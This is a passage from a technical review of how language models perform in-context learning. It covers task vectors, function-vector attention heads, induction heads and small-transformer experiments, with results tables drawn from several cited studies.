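Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, decomposed the task vector with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express an activation as a sum of a few directions, or "features", from a large learned set. They worked mainly with Gemma-1 2B and averaged the hidden states at the arrow tokens over many prompts. Decomposing this average directly gave mostly irrelevant features, and the vector rebuilt from them had a weaker effect on the task. They therefore adjusted the features' weights to preserve the effect with as few features as possible, which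 removed about 70% of them.

The remaining features included "task-execution features". In ordinary text, the feature for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym. In few-shot prompts, about 90% of the total activation of these features fell on the arrows, and most of them improved performance on only one task when added alone. An effect on the task is expected, since the procedure selected features for it. Their behavior in ordinary text is better evidence because the procedure did not optimize for it. This behavior suggests that the model has reusable features for an upcoming relation and that demonstrations activate them.

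### From a successful patch to a task representation

It is a further step to conclude that the model *uses* a task representation when it performs ICL. Harding (2023), whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, requires both that a pattern of activations carry information about something and that the system use this information to perform its task. Applied to task vectors, the inference needs three premises:

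1. The vector is sufficient for the model to perform the task.
2. The vector does not depend on the query.
3. The ordinary run, with demonstrations in the prompt, relies on the vector.

**Sufficiency.** The injection experiment directly supports this premise. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes how patching only some directions of an activation can switch on a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the model's normal behavior. In an earlier experiment by Makelov and colleagues, patching one misleading direction in an MLP's output reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole output changed it by only 8%. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the whole state with one that the model itself had produced, which doesn't switch on dormant pathways.

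*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the task vector acts as a single demonstration, formed as a weighted blend of the original ones. Running the model on "Corn →" with the vector injected would then resemble a one-shot prompt. A blended demonstration could work for many queries, so the basic injection results fit this explanation about as well as they fit the idea that the vector encodes an abstract rule.

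Sufficiency also doesn't show where the model worked out the task. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation copied from a clean run already reflects clean versions of everything before it. So the state at layer L carries the results of all the earlier layers, including work done at other positions.

**Independence from the query.** The dummy query supports the second premise, because a vector formed after "Plum" works for "Corn". The vector therefore contains enough information to apply the rule to other queries, though it may also contain harmless information about plums. The test doesn't show what happens when the real query is present from the start. The model could begin combining "Corn" with the rule well before layer L, in which case an ordinary run might never contain the rule in the separate form that the dummy query produces.

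The clusters are weaker evidence of a task representation than they appear, because prompts about countries and prompts about letters use different words, and that difference alone could separate the vectors. Li and colleagues partly addressed this with simple linear classifiers, which identified the task almost perfectly from nearly every formatting token in the prompt ("Q", "A", the colons and the line breaks). Accuracy stayed high among tasks that share a vocabulary, so different words do not fully explain the result. But when they transplanted the tokens' hidden states into prompts without demonstrations, only the last colon, just before the answer, reliably restored the task. On most tasks, the other tokens gave nearly zero accuracy. Many tokens therefore carry information about the task without working as task vectors, and finding that information in a cluster or with a classifier does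 not show that the model uses it there.

The third premise, that the model relies on the task vector in an ordinary run, is the hardest to establish because the injection experiment omits the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues tested it by giving the model demonstrations of one task and injecting the vector of another at the final arrow. With next-letter demonstrations, the model gave the next letter 92% of the time without injection, and the capital letter 77% of the time when the uppercase vector was injected. The model followed the gerund vector over past-tense demonstrations in 95% of cases, and the "first in the list" vector over "last in the list" demonstrations in 78%. This last result is less convincing because the LLaMA models mostly name the first letter even without a vector or demonstrations.

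Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model mainly relies on θ and largely disregards the demonstrations after layer L. The test shows that a vector can override demonstrations that the model could still attend to, but it is less clear that the model would have made little use of them without the patch. Later heads compute their attention queries from the arrow's state, which the patch has replaced, so the uppercase vector may have changed what those heads retrieved. Replacing the entire state is also likely to disrupt the original task, whether or not the state contains a distinct task vector, because the model produces its answer from the arrow's position.

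In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain the general limit of such evidence using a model that refuses requests. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, this supports a claim about the effect of that change on the prompts tested, but it does not show that the activation is *the* mechanism of refusal, since other explanations may fit the same result. The same limit applies to the arrow's state in the conflict test.

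Better evidence comes from an experiment done without injecting anything. In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) had models translate between English and French with examples in the prompt, but blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onward. If the model still needed the examples after that layer, translation would suffer. In LLaMA 7B, quality stopped improving once the examples were visible up to about layer 14 of 32 for translation into English, and about layer 18 for translation into French. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, this happened only around layer 25 of 32. When the researchers also blocked attention to the sentence being translated, LLaMA and GPT-Neo never reached normal quality. So the later layers need the sentence being translated but hardly need the examples, as f(x; θ) requires.

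This supports half of the third premise. In its later layers, an ordinary run uses information it has already extracted from the examples, at least for translation. But with the blocking in place, every position in the query could still hold some of that information, so it may not all be in one vector at the last delimiter. Testing this would require removing the task information from the delimiter in an ordinary run while leaving the rest of the delimiter's state intact. Replacing the whole residual stream there would change the rest of the state too, so a finer test has to work with the separate contributions that the attention heads add to the stream.

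## Function vectors and the attention heads that carry them

Todd and colleagues looked for something smaller than the whole residual stream that could represent the task. They averaged GPT-J's hidden states at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of a run without demonstrations. The model then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. Since only attention heads can bring information about the demonstrations to that token, they next tested each head separately and kept the few with the largest effect on the answer. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the function vector (FV).

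### Measuring one head's effect

The method uses two sets of ten-shot prompts for every task t. In the intact prompts, Pₜ, the demonstrations show the task correctly and the model gets the query right. In the shuffled prompts, the outputs no longer match their inputs. The first step is to run the model on the intact prompts and average each head's output at the last token:

āₗⱼᵗ = (1/|Pₜ|) Σₚ aₗⱼ(p)

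Here aₗⱼ(p) is the output of head j in layer l on prompt p. Todd and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts per task. Because the queries vary from prompt to prompt, averaging removes most of what a head adds about any particular query. Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query for the same purpose.

Next, the researcher runs the model on a shuffled prompt p̃, replaces the output of one head with its average for the task, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer y rises. This is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

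CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃) = P(y | p̃, with aₗⱼ replaced by āₗⱼᵗ) − P(y | p̃)

Suppose a model is given the shuffled antonym prompt "hot → light, tall → cold, dark → short, fast →", shortened to three demonstrations, and gives "slow" a probability of 0.10 (all numbers here are invented). Replacing one head's output raises the probability to 0.16, so the CIE is 0.06. On a second shuffled prompt, the replacement raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.22, a CIE of 0.02. The head's average for antonyms over these two prompts is 0.04. If its averages for country capitals and past tense are 0.08 and 0.00, its average indirect effect (AIE) over the three tasks is also 0.04.

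An AIE of 0.04 would be high. The largest for any head is about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues used 25 shuffled prompts per task, and 18 tasks for GPT-J. They took the heads with the highest AIE as the set A and defined the function vector for task t as

vₜ = Σ āₗⱼᵗ, summed over the heads in A

The set A contains 10 heads in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B, about 2% of each model's heads. The same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. In few-shot prompts, the ten GPT-J heads attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations.

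Like other methods that patch from shuffled prompts, this selection can miss heads that matter only in combination and heads that convey only what kind of word the answer should be.

### What the vector does in other prompts

Todd and colleagues tested the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J, layer 26 in Llama 2 70B):

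h′ₗ = hₗ + vₜ

Adding the vector keeps what the model has already computed about the query, whereas replacing the state would remove it. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tense and plurals.

| Model | No demonstrations | With FV | Shuffled demonstrations | With FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
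| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly after ten intact demonstrations. The 57.5% is the share of GPT-J's few-shot successes that the vector recovers. Accuracy with the vector could be lower across all queries, although dropping this filter lowered GPT-J's accuracy only slightly, and on only a few tasks. The scoring was also lenient on answers longer than one token, because only the first token had to be right.

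Accuracy differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the function vector and no demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 83.2% on country capitals but 19.7% on past tense. Across 34 other tasks, GPT-J averaged 46.1% and Llama 2 70B averaged 74.2%. The vector had little effect in GPT-J on synonyms, sentiment and naming an athlete's sport.

For comparison, adding the averaged hidden state at the same layer gave GPT-J only 9.5% accuracy without demonstrations. This suggests that most of what the averaged state contains does not help when added to another prompt. It does not show that function vectors are better than the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues, who replaced the state instead of adding to it and chose the best layer on held-out data.

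Adding the whole sum at layer 9 supplies some of the information earlier than it would normally be available, because some of GPT-J's ten heads are in later layers, one of them in layer 24. This seems to matter little in practice. When Todd and colleagues instead added each head's average at its own layer, the results were about as good overall, somewhat worse for French and better for past tense.

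Todd and colleagues extracted all the vectors from prompts in one format, with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. They then added the vectors to prompts in 20 other formats, including arrows and "input/output" labels. This raised GPT-J's average accuracy without demonstrations from 6.2% to 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. The vectors therefore work in formats they were not extracted from, but this result doesn't show whether prompts in another format would produce the same vectors.

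The vector also works in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues added it at the last token of the sentence and again at every token the model generated. After "The word 'limitless', means", GPT-J normally continues with "without limits", but with the antonym vector it continues with "finite". Over five such sentence frames, the right antonym appeared within five tokens 46% to 68% of the time, up from less than 3%. With the French vector, the model sometimes kept writing in French after translating the word, even though the vector came from one-word demonstrations. The vectors worked less well in the frame "When I think of x, I usually", where the right answer appeared only 19.0% of the time for French and 16.1% for past tense, perhaps because a sentence that starts this way can continue naturally in many ways.

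### A trigger or a list of likely answers?

A vector could produce results like these simply by raising the probability of all words of one kind, such as French words or capital cities. When Todd and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vectors, the top tokens for several of them were such words. For country capitals, the top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid".

To test whether the list of likely answers was enough to produce the effect, they built new vectors that gave the top 100 tokens nearly the same probabilities as the original vectors did. On antonyms in GPT-J, the original vector reached 48.2% accuracy and the imitation 4.8%. The imitation did much better on country capitals, with 58.1% against the original's 83.2%, so for some tasks the list of likely answers accounts for a good part of the effect. Matching probabilities over the full vocabulary raised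 the imitation's accuracy on antonyms to 39.6%, but this result is harder to interpret because a vector that matches the original on 50,000 tokens may resemble it in other ways too.

The effect on individual queries is also specific. With "South Africa" as the query, the capitals vector raised the log-probability of the first part of "Pretoria" by 4.7 and those of other South African cities by similar amounts. It raised the log-probability of "London" by only 1.3.

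The function vector for antonyms also can't be a fixed step between word embeddings, like one that might lead from "France" to "Paris". If adding v to "big" gave "small", adding v to "small" would have to give "big". Then 2v = 0, so v would be zero. The vector must therefore work through some further computation that depends on the query.

Adding the vector at different layers gives further evidence that it does not act directly on the output probabilities. It works best in early and middle layers, and its effect drops sharply about two-thirds of the way through the network, after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. A vector that acted directly on the output probabilities should still work near the end. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear computations in the layers that follow, and that these do not happen if it is added too late. The residual stream tends to grow with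 depth, so a vector of fixed size is relatively smaller in later layers, but this growth is gradual and would not by itself explain a sharp drop.

### Induction heads, the earlier explanation

Before function vectors, the leading mechanistic explanation of ICL was the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties, measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying). After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head therefore raises the probability of "sat".

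Predicting "sat" after a second "cat" takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the other head, called the induction head, forms a query that matches this record, attends to "sat" and copies it. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

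Olsson and colleagues measured ICL as how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4, and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form them, improved little on this measure. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on the previous token, one-layer models improved too. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all ICL by this measure.

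On this evidence, they proposed that induction heads might also account for most ICL in large models. They acknowledged that they had no ablations for their largest models, and that something else could form in the same window and explain both changes.

Copying also does not obviously explain how the model would complete the corn prompt. The prompt ends with an arrow, and the tokens after earlier arrows are "Red" and "Green". A strict induction head would make both more likely, but they are the right kind of word and the wrong answers. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that induction heads mostly belong with the heads for task recognition. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads perform a looser version of induction, in which similar tokens can stand in for identical ones, but the model would still have to get from "Red" and "Green" to "Yellow", which never appears in the prompt.

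Like induction heads, the heads Todd and colleagues identified attend to the demonstrations' outputs. But only three of the ten GPT-J heads had high prefix-matching scores (0.31 to 0.56) when tested on repeated random tokens. The other seven attend to outputs in few-shot prompts but did not show the induction pattern in this test.

### Which heads does the model need?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared how much induction heads and FV heads matter in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random sequences, and an FV score, which is Todd and colleagues' causal effect averaged over tasks. They took the top 2% on each score as the induction heads and FV heads. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other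 five.

The scores are nevertheless correlated. In most models, a typical FV head has a higher induction score than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranks similarly high on FV score. Removing a large share of heads by induction score, such as the top 10%, would therefore also remove many FV heads, and the damage would look like evidence that induction heads matter. To address this, Yin and Steinhardt also ran ablations "with exclusion", which removed the top heads on one score but spared those in the top 2% on the other.

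They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output over all the tasks. This removes what the head contributes about the current task but keeps whatever it contributes to every prompt. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the heads, with ten demonstrations in each prompt.

Without exclusion, removing FV heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads. With exclusion, in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads had about the same effect as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap between FV and induction heads widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had about the same effect.

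The results differed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing FV heads did, although less so as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two explanations thus comes from measuring different abilities. Induction heads can help a model use a long text, for instance to predict the second half of a name it has already seen, even if they contribute little to inferring a task from ten pairs.

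*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar division in a standard model, a model that gained layers during training, and a model that runs some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. On ordinary text, the harm from removing FV heads soon leveled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position in the 4,096-token context and eventually became larger in the two nonstandard models. Those two models also relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks than the standard model did, so the balance between the two kinds of heads depends on architecture as well as size.

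Yin and Steinhardt's ablation shows that ordinary few-shot prompting depends on the heads that the function vector comes from, which injection cannot show. Their comparison with induction heads somewhat favors FV heads, though, because they selected FV heads for their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Evaluating on new tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it. The ablation also doesn't show that the model uses the heads' outputs as one summed vector. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) argues from experiments on three Pythia models that the heads include both "writers" and "cancellers". If so, removing them all together measures only the net of their opposing effects.

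### How the heads change during training

The Pythia models come with saved checkpoints, so Yin and Steinhardt could follow individual heads through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their average induction score rose steeply and then leveled off. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many heads that became FV heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their FV scores rose. They found no head that changed from an FV head to an induction head.

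Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. The first is that induction is a simple precursor that a model learns early and that some heads replace once a more effective mechanism becomes available. This fits the order of events, but some FV heads never had high induction scores, so induction cannot be a necessary stage for every head. The second is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They consider this less likely, because removing FV heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage. As a more direct test, they suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop.

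Few-shot accuracy starts to improve at about the time that induction heads appear, well before FV heads do. Mature FV heads therefore cannot explain the early improvement, and induction heads are an obvious candidate. The timing is approximate because there are only eight checkpoints per model.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a mechanism that would help explain the change from one kind of head to the other. The task is addition with every answer one too high, as in "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", so the model should continue with 7. The proposed circuit has the structure of an induction circuit, but the heads at the final equals sign write the function "+1" instead of copying an earlier token. Each head contributes a different part of the function, and together their outputs make the expected answer more likely. Path patching in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of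 7 to 8 billion parameters gave some evidence of the same mechanism. A head could therefore keep the attention pattern of an induction head while the information it moves becomes more abstract.

### Choosing heads without shuffled prompts

Causal selection is slow because it needs a separate run for every head on every shuffled prompt. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, propose a cheaper way, which compares what a head does in a task's prompts with what it does in ordinary text. From a large sample of web text, they estimate how much attention a head pays, on average, from one type of token to another, and the average value it picks up from each type. For a current token of type s, the head's expected output is

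ẑₛ = Σₜ Pₛₜ μₜ

In this formula t stands for a token type, Pₛₜ is the average attention from s to t, and μₜ is the average value at tokens of type t. This is the head's "mean field". If every prompt for a task ends in a colon, the head's deviation is

r = (average output at the final colon in the task's prompts) − ẑ_colon

The method ranks heads by the length of r, so a head whose output is unusual in antonym prompts ranks above one whose output is large but much the same at every colon. After the initial pass over the web text, the ranking takes only one run per prompt and needs no shuffled versions. The selected heads' deviations can also replace their raw averages in the function vector.

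In GPT-J, the ten heads with the largest deviations included 4 to 7 of Todd and colleagues' ten, depending on the task. Function vectors from the two sets of heads did about equally well on all three tasks tested (antonyms, country capitals and past tense), while vectors from ten random heads scored at most 1%.

The results for Gemma-2-2B were less even. The two selections shared only two or three heads of ten. Adler and colleagues combined each selection with each kind of vector and measured accuracy without demonstrations:

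| Task | Causal heads, raw average | Causal heads, deviation | Mean-field heads, raw average | Mean-field heads, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

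Adler and colleagues describe the mean-field selection as comparable to the causal one. That description fits GPT-J, but in Gemma the mean-field selection failed completely on capitals and currencies. Averaged over the six tasks, Todd and colleagues' full procedure (first column) reached 38%, the full mean-field procedure (last column) reached 39%, and causal selection with deviation vectors did best at 58%. Subtracting the head's usual output therefore seems to help more in constructing the vector than in choosing the heads.

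Adler and colleagues also found that adding each head's vector at its own layer, instead of adding all the vectors as one sum, raised accuracy by about 13 points on average. For translation with mean-field heads and deviations, accuracy rose from 26% to 71%. A low score in the table can therefore result from a poor way of adding the vectors as well as from a poor choice of heads.

The antonym results also give some reason to doubt that a single set of heads carries the task. In Gemma, the causal heads are mostly in layers 12 to 15 and the mean-field heads in layers 6 to 9. The sets share only two heads, yet both produce a working vector. The earlier heads may supply information that the later ones use, in which case the two sets would belong to different stages of the same computation, but Adler and colleagues did not test this.

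In GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), the deviation vector for capitals made the model name a capital city on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. The vector was enough to specify the kind of answer, but the model failed to match the answer to the country in the query.

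## How task vectors arise in training, and what one vector cannot carry

To find out when and why task vectors form, researchers train small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, whose number and format they control. In a pretrained language model, the vectors have already formed, and the training data contain too many tasks to list.

### A vector that identifies one of K known rules

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) trains a two-layer transformer on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Before training, the researchers drew K tables of transition probabilities, one for each ten-state chain, and kept them fixed. Each training sequence came from one of these chains and had no label, so the network could identify the chain only from the transitions in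 the sequence. The chain corresponds to the task, and the sequence so far corresponds to the demonstrations.

When K was small, the trained network worked in four steps:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous state to each position.
2. The first MLP turns each pair of neighboring states into a vector, λ.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence.
4. The second MLP combines the average with the current state and outputs the probabilities of the next one.

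In symbols,

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), and prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

The average φ is a task vector in Hendel and colleagues' sense, since it summarizes the context and a later layer applies it to the current input. Averaging suits this purpose because the log-likelihood of a sequence under a given chain is a sum over neighboring pairs.

Step 2 has to be nonlinear, which is why the circuit needs an MLP as well as attention. Suppose one chain alternates between A and B, while another tends to produce long runs of each. Both visit A half the time. If λ were the sum of one vector for the previous state and another for the current state, its average over the pairs AB and BA would equal its average over AA and BB, so φ would be the same for both chains.

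To test whether φ carries the rule, Gibson and colleagues took φ from one chain's sequence and patched it into a run on another chain's sequence. The network, trained on 128 chains, then applied the first chain's transition table to the current state of the second sequence. The patch replaced only the output of the second attention layer and left the information about the current state intact, so it isolates the rule better than the conflict test in LLaMA, which replaced the entire residual stream at the arrow.

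Gibson and colleagues estimated how many bits of information φ carries about which chain produced the sequence. During training, the estimate rose toward the maximum of log₂ K, which is 7 bits for 128 chains. To see what form this information takes, they trained linear decoders to recover either the identity of the chain or the transition frequencies in the sequence, and compared φ with vectors optimized for the opposite purpose. The decoders recovered identity better from φ than from the comparison vectors, provided K was not too large for the network's width, but they never recovered transition frequencies better from φ. So φ seems to represent the posterior over the known chains, as the Bayesian account suggests, rather than a summary of the data.

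### When the network does without one

With more than about 94 chains, the network first formed an induction head, which computes the transition frequencies from the sequence itself. It therefore works for chains the network has never seen and needs no task vector. With further training, the network could still switch to recognizing chains, as Wurgaft and colleagues also found. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this switch would never happen above roughly 7,000 chains, although they extrapolated that figure from training times.

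The threshold of 94 depends on which circuit the network learns faster. When the researchers slowed the learning of the attention pattern that the induction head needs, without changing the architecture, the threshold about doubled. When they gave the second MLP the chain's identity directly, which makes recognition easier to learn, the threshold rose about tenfold. A task vector can therefore form because the network learns to use one sooner than it learns the alternative, even if the alternative would generalize better.

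The upper limit seems to come from the network's capacity. In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, the number of chains it could usefully memorize grew roughly exponentially with the width of φ, up to a width of about 100. Removing one hidden layer from the MLP that reads φ reduced this number tenfold, while adding a layer to the MLP that writes φ made almost no difference. Turning a task vector into the right predictions is apparently harder than producing one that distinguishes the tasks.

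The same stripped-down circuit could also learn new rules. If φ had at least about 100 dimensions, one for each entry in a transition table, and training included enough different chains, the circuit predicted unseen chains about as well as the best general method. In this setting, a vector can therefore carry a rule that was absent from training, but it needs enough dimensions to represent the whole rule, whereas 7 bits are enough to identify one of 128 known chains.

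### How prompt format and model size affect the vector

Results for regression are more mixed. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style transformers on prompts whose outputs follow a hidden linear rule, y = w · x, with a new w in each prompt. In a three-layer model with six-dimensional inputs, injecting a task vector into prompts without demonstrations reduced the mean squared error to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. They extracted this vector from 50 prompts per task. Vectors extracted from a single prompt did no better than guessing, perhaps because regression rules vary continuously and nearby rules are hard to tell apart.

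The vector appeared only when each output directly followed its input. The model stored it at the output tokens, and the researchers injected it at a placeholder token before the query. When they put an arrow between input and output, none of four extraction methods found a usable vector. This is surprising because Hendel and colleagues found the vector at the arrow in language models. Yang and colleagues suggest that language models learn from ordinary text what an arrow means and use it as a place to summarize the task. In their own experiments, inputs and outputs always came in the same order, so the arrow added no information.

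Model size also mattered, but not in one direction. Four changes had the following effects:

- More layers weakened the vector in linear regression. With six-dimensional inputs, three-layer models mostly held it in the second layer, while in models with five or six layers no single layer gave results much better than guessing.
- Wider embeddings weakened it in regression but strengthened it on a discrete task, predicting (ax + b) mod 1,000 for one of nine choices of a and b.
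- More demonstrations helped at first and then hurt. In some models the vector was clearest after about four examples and later dispersed.
- Restricting attention to the last three to seven tokens made the vector more stable, at a small cost to ordinary ICL.

Yang and colleagues explain the first two results by whether the model has another way to solve the task. A larger model may be able to compute a least-squares answer directly from the examples, so it does not have to store the rule. Restricting attention prevents this, and the model can then use earlier examples only through a running summary. The explanation agrees with the Markov-chain results, where the task vector also competes with a method that uses the context directly.

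The best layer also varied by task. It was the third of six for a sinusoidal version of the regression task and a late layer for the discrete one. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* gives a reason extraction can fail in a network's last layers. In some of its experiments, those layers probably still contained the task information but had recoded it for predicting the next token.

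### Training a model to form a task vector

Since ordinary training produces weak or scattered vectors in these small models, Yang and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards a strong one. For each prompt, the model minimizes

Σᵢ [ ℓ(M(Pᵢ), f(xᵢ₊₁)) + ℓ(M(x_test; hᵢ), f(x_test)) ]

Here ℓ is the prediction error. The first term is the usual error on the next example, given the i examples before it. To compute the second, the training procedure takes the hidden state hᵢ after example i, at a layer chosen in advance, injects it into a run with only a test input, and measures the error on that input. The model can reduce the second term only by encoding the rule in hᵢ.

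In eight-layer models, injection was nearly useless after ordinary training, but after training with the extra term it performed about as well as the demonstrations, unless the chosen layer was one of the earliest. Ordinary ICL stayed about the same on the regression tasks. The models handled some unfamiliar prompts better, such as those where the rule changes partway through, but did worse when the researchers scaled up the inputs and weights in linear regression. On the synthetic documents that Xie and colleagues designed, the extra term also improved ordinary ICL and made it more robust to wrong labels. These are all small models, so it is unclear whether the method would help a large language model, which forms usable vectors for many simple tasks without it.

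### The vector as one blended demonstration

Dong and colleagues study a different kind of small model, a transformer with linear attention trained on regression prompts that do contain arrow tokens. They show mathematically that gradient descent can settle on a solution in which the first layer joins each input with its output and writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations at every arrow. Later layers then treat each arrow as one more demonstration. From this, they conjecture that an injected task vector acts as a single demonstration, built as a linear combination of the originals. In the ICLR 2026 version, they call it a "representative" demonstration.

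Models trained with and without arrows reach about the same error, so the sums at the arrows do not improve predictions. They become useful if training randomly drops tokens, because a sum preserves information about missing demonstrations. Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalization could have a similar effect to dropout in large models that train without it, but this is speculative. Their model forms vectors at the arrows, unlike the ones Yang and colleagues trained. The two set-ups differ in their attention, position encodings and much else, so neither settles whether an arrow helps.

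The conjecture has a consequence for what the vector can convey. The one-step formula of von Oswald and colleagues estimates the rule as

W′ = Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ

up to a constant, and the prediction for a query x is W′x. Each demonstration can contribute a new direction to the output. If a task vector replaces them with a single blended pair, x̄ = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ and ȳ = Σᵢ βᵢyᵢ, the estimate becomes

W′ = ȳ x̄ᵀ, so W′x = ȳ (x̄ · x)

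This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie along a single line. The query changes only where on that line the prediction falls.

Such a matrix cannot swap two different vectors unless one is the negative of the other. Suppose Wx = y and Wy = x. Both outputs lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1, and W either copies x or reverses its sign.

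For example, let "a" be the vector (1, 0) and "A" the vector (0, 1), and let the demonstrations be a → A and A → a. Adding the two demonstrations' contributions gives a matrix that swaps the coordinates, which is correct. Blending the demonstrations equally gives one pair, (½, ½) → (½, ½), and the query "a" then yields (¼, ¼), which favors neither answer. Unequal weights would favor the same answer for both queries.

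### Testing swaps in a language model

Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B by mixing a task with its reverse, so that a prompt might contain "a → A" and "B → b". Every query still has one right answer. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations and with a task vector.

| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse direction | Demonstrations, mixed | Vector, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
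| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| Present and gerund | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Present and past | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |

On the letter task, the model with the vector produced the right letter but not reliably the right case. The model did much better with the vector on the two exceptions that the theory allows. Its accuracy at copying letters was 98% with the vector and 100% with demonstrations, and its accuracy on antonyms was 73% with the vector and 83% with demonstrations. The antonym result supports the theory only if Llama-7B represents "happy" and "sad" as roughly opposite vectors, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it does.

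The letter and gerund results are the clearest. On past tense, the model scored only 52% even with the demonstrations themselves, although it could do either direction on its own almost perfectly. Much of the difficulty there therefore comes from the mixture, not the vector.

Taken literally, the rank argument also predicts failures that don't occur. A matrix that sends every query to the same line could not convert 26 different letters to uppercase, yet the vector does this with 91% accuracy. Llama-7B must therefore store the letter pairs in its weights and use the vector only to select the mapping. In the Markov-chain network, a single vector φ can select a full 10 × 10 table because a nonlinear MLP takes both φ and the current state as input. Rank therefore limits what a linear attention layer can learn from a blended demonstration, but not which stored mappings a vector can select.

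The vector may fail on mixed tasks because Llama-7B has no single stored mapping for "swap the case" that a vector could select. The model may instead select one of two familiar mappings only after it processes the query. If the extraction prompt ends in a lowercase letter, the state at its last arrow could already represent "make it uppercase", and injecting that state would then give the right answer to about half the queries. The mixed scores in the table are roughly half of the one-way scores, which fits this explanation. But a blended demonstration would also produce this pattern, so the scores are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Sorting the errors by the query in the extraction prompt would be a simple test.

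The comparison with a one-shot prompt is also only approximate. In small linear transformers, the vector performed about as well as one demonstration. In Llama-13B, it often did better:

| Task type | One demonstration | Vector, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 70% | 69% |
| Algorithmic | 74% | 86% |
| Translation | 58% | 74% |
| Linguistic | 56% | 85% |
| Mixed directions | 45% | 51% |

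These numbers don't refute the conjecture, because a blend of ten demonstrations could well be more informative than one chosen at random. But they show that "one demonstration" describes the vector's form better than its strength.

### Longer outputs and several vectors

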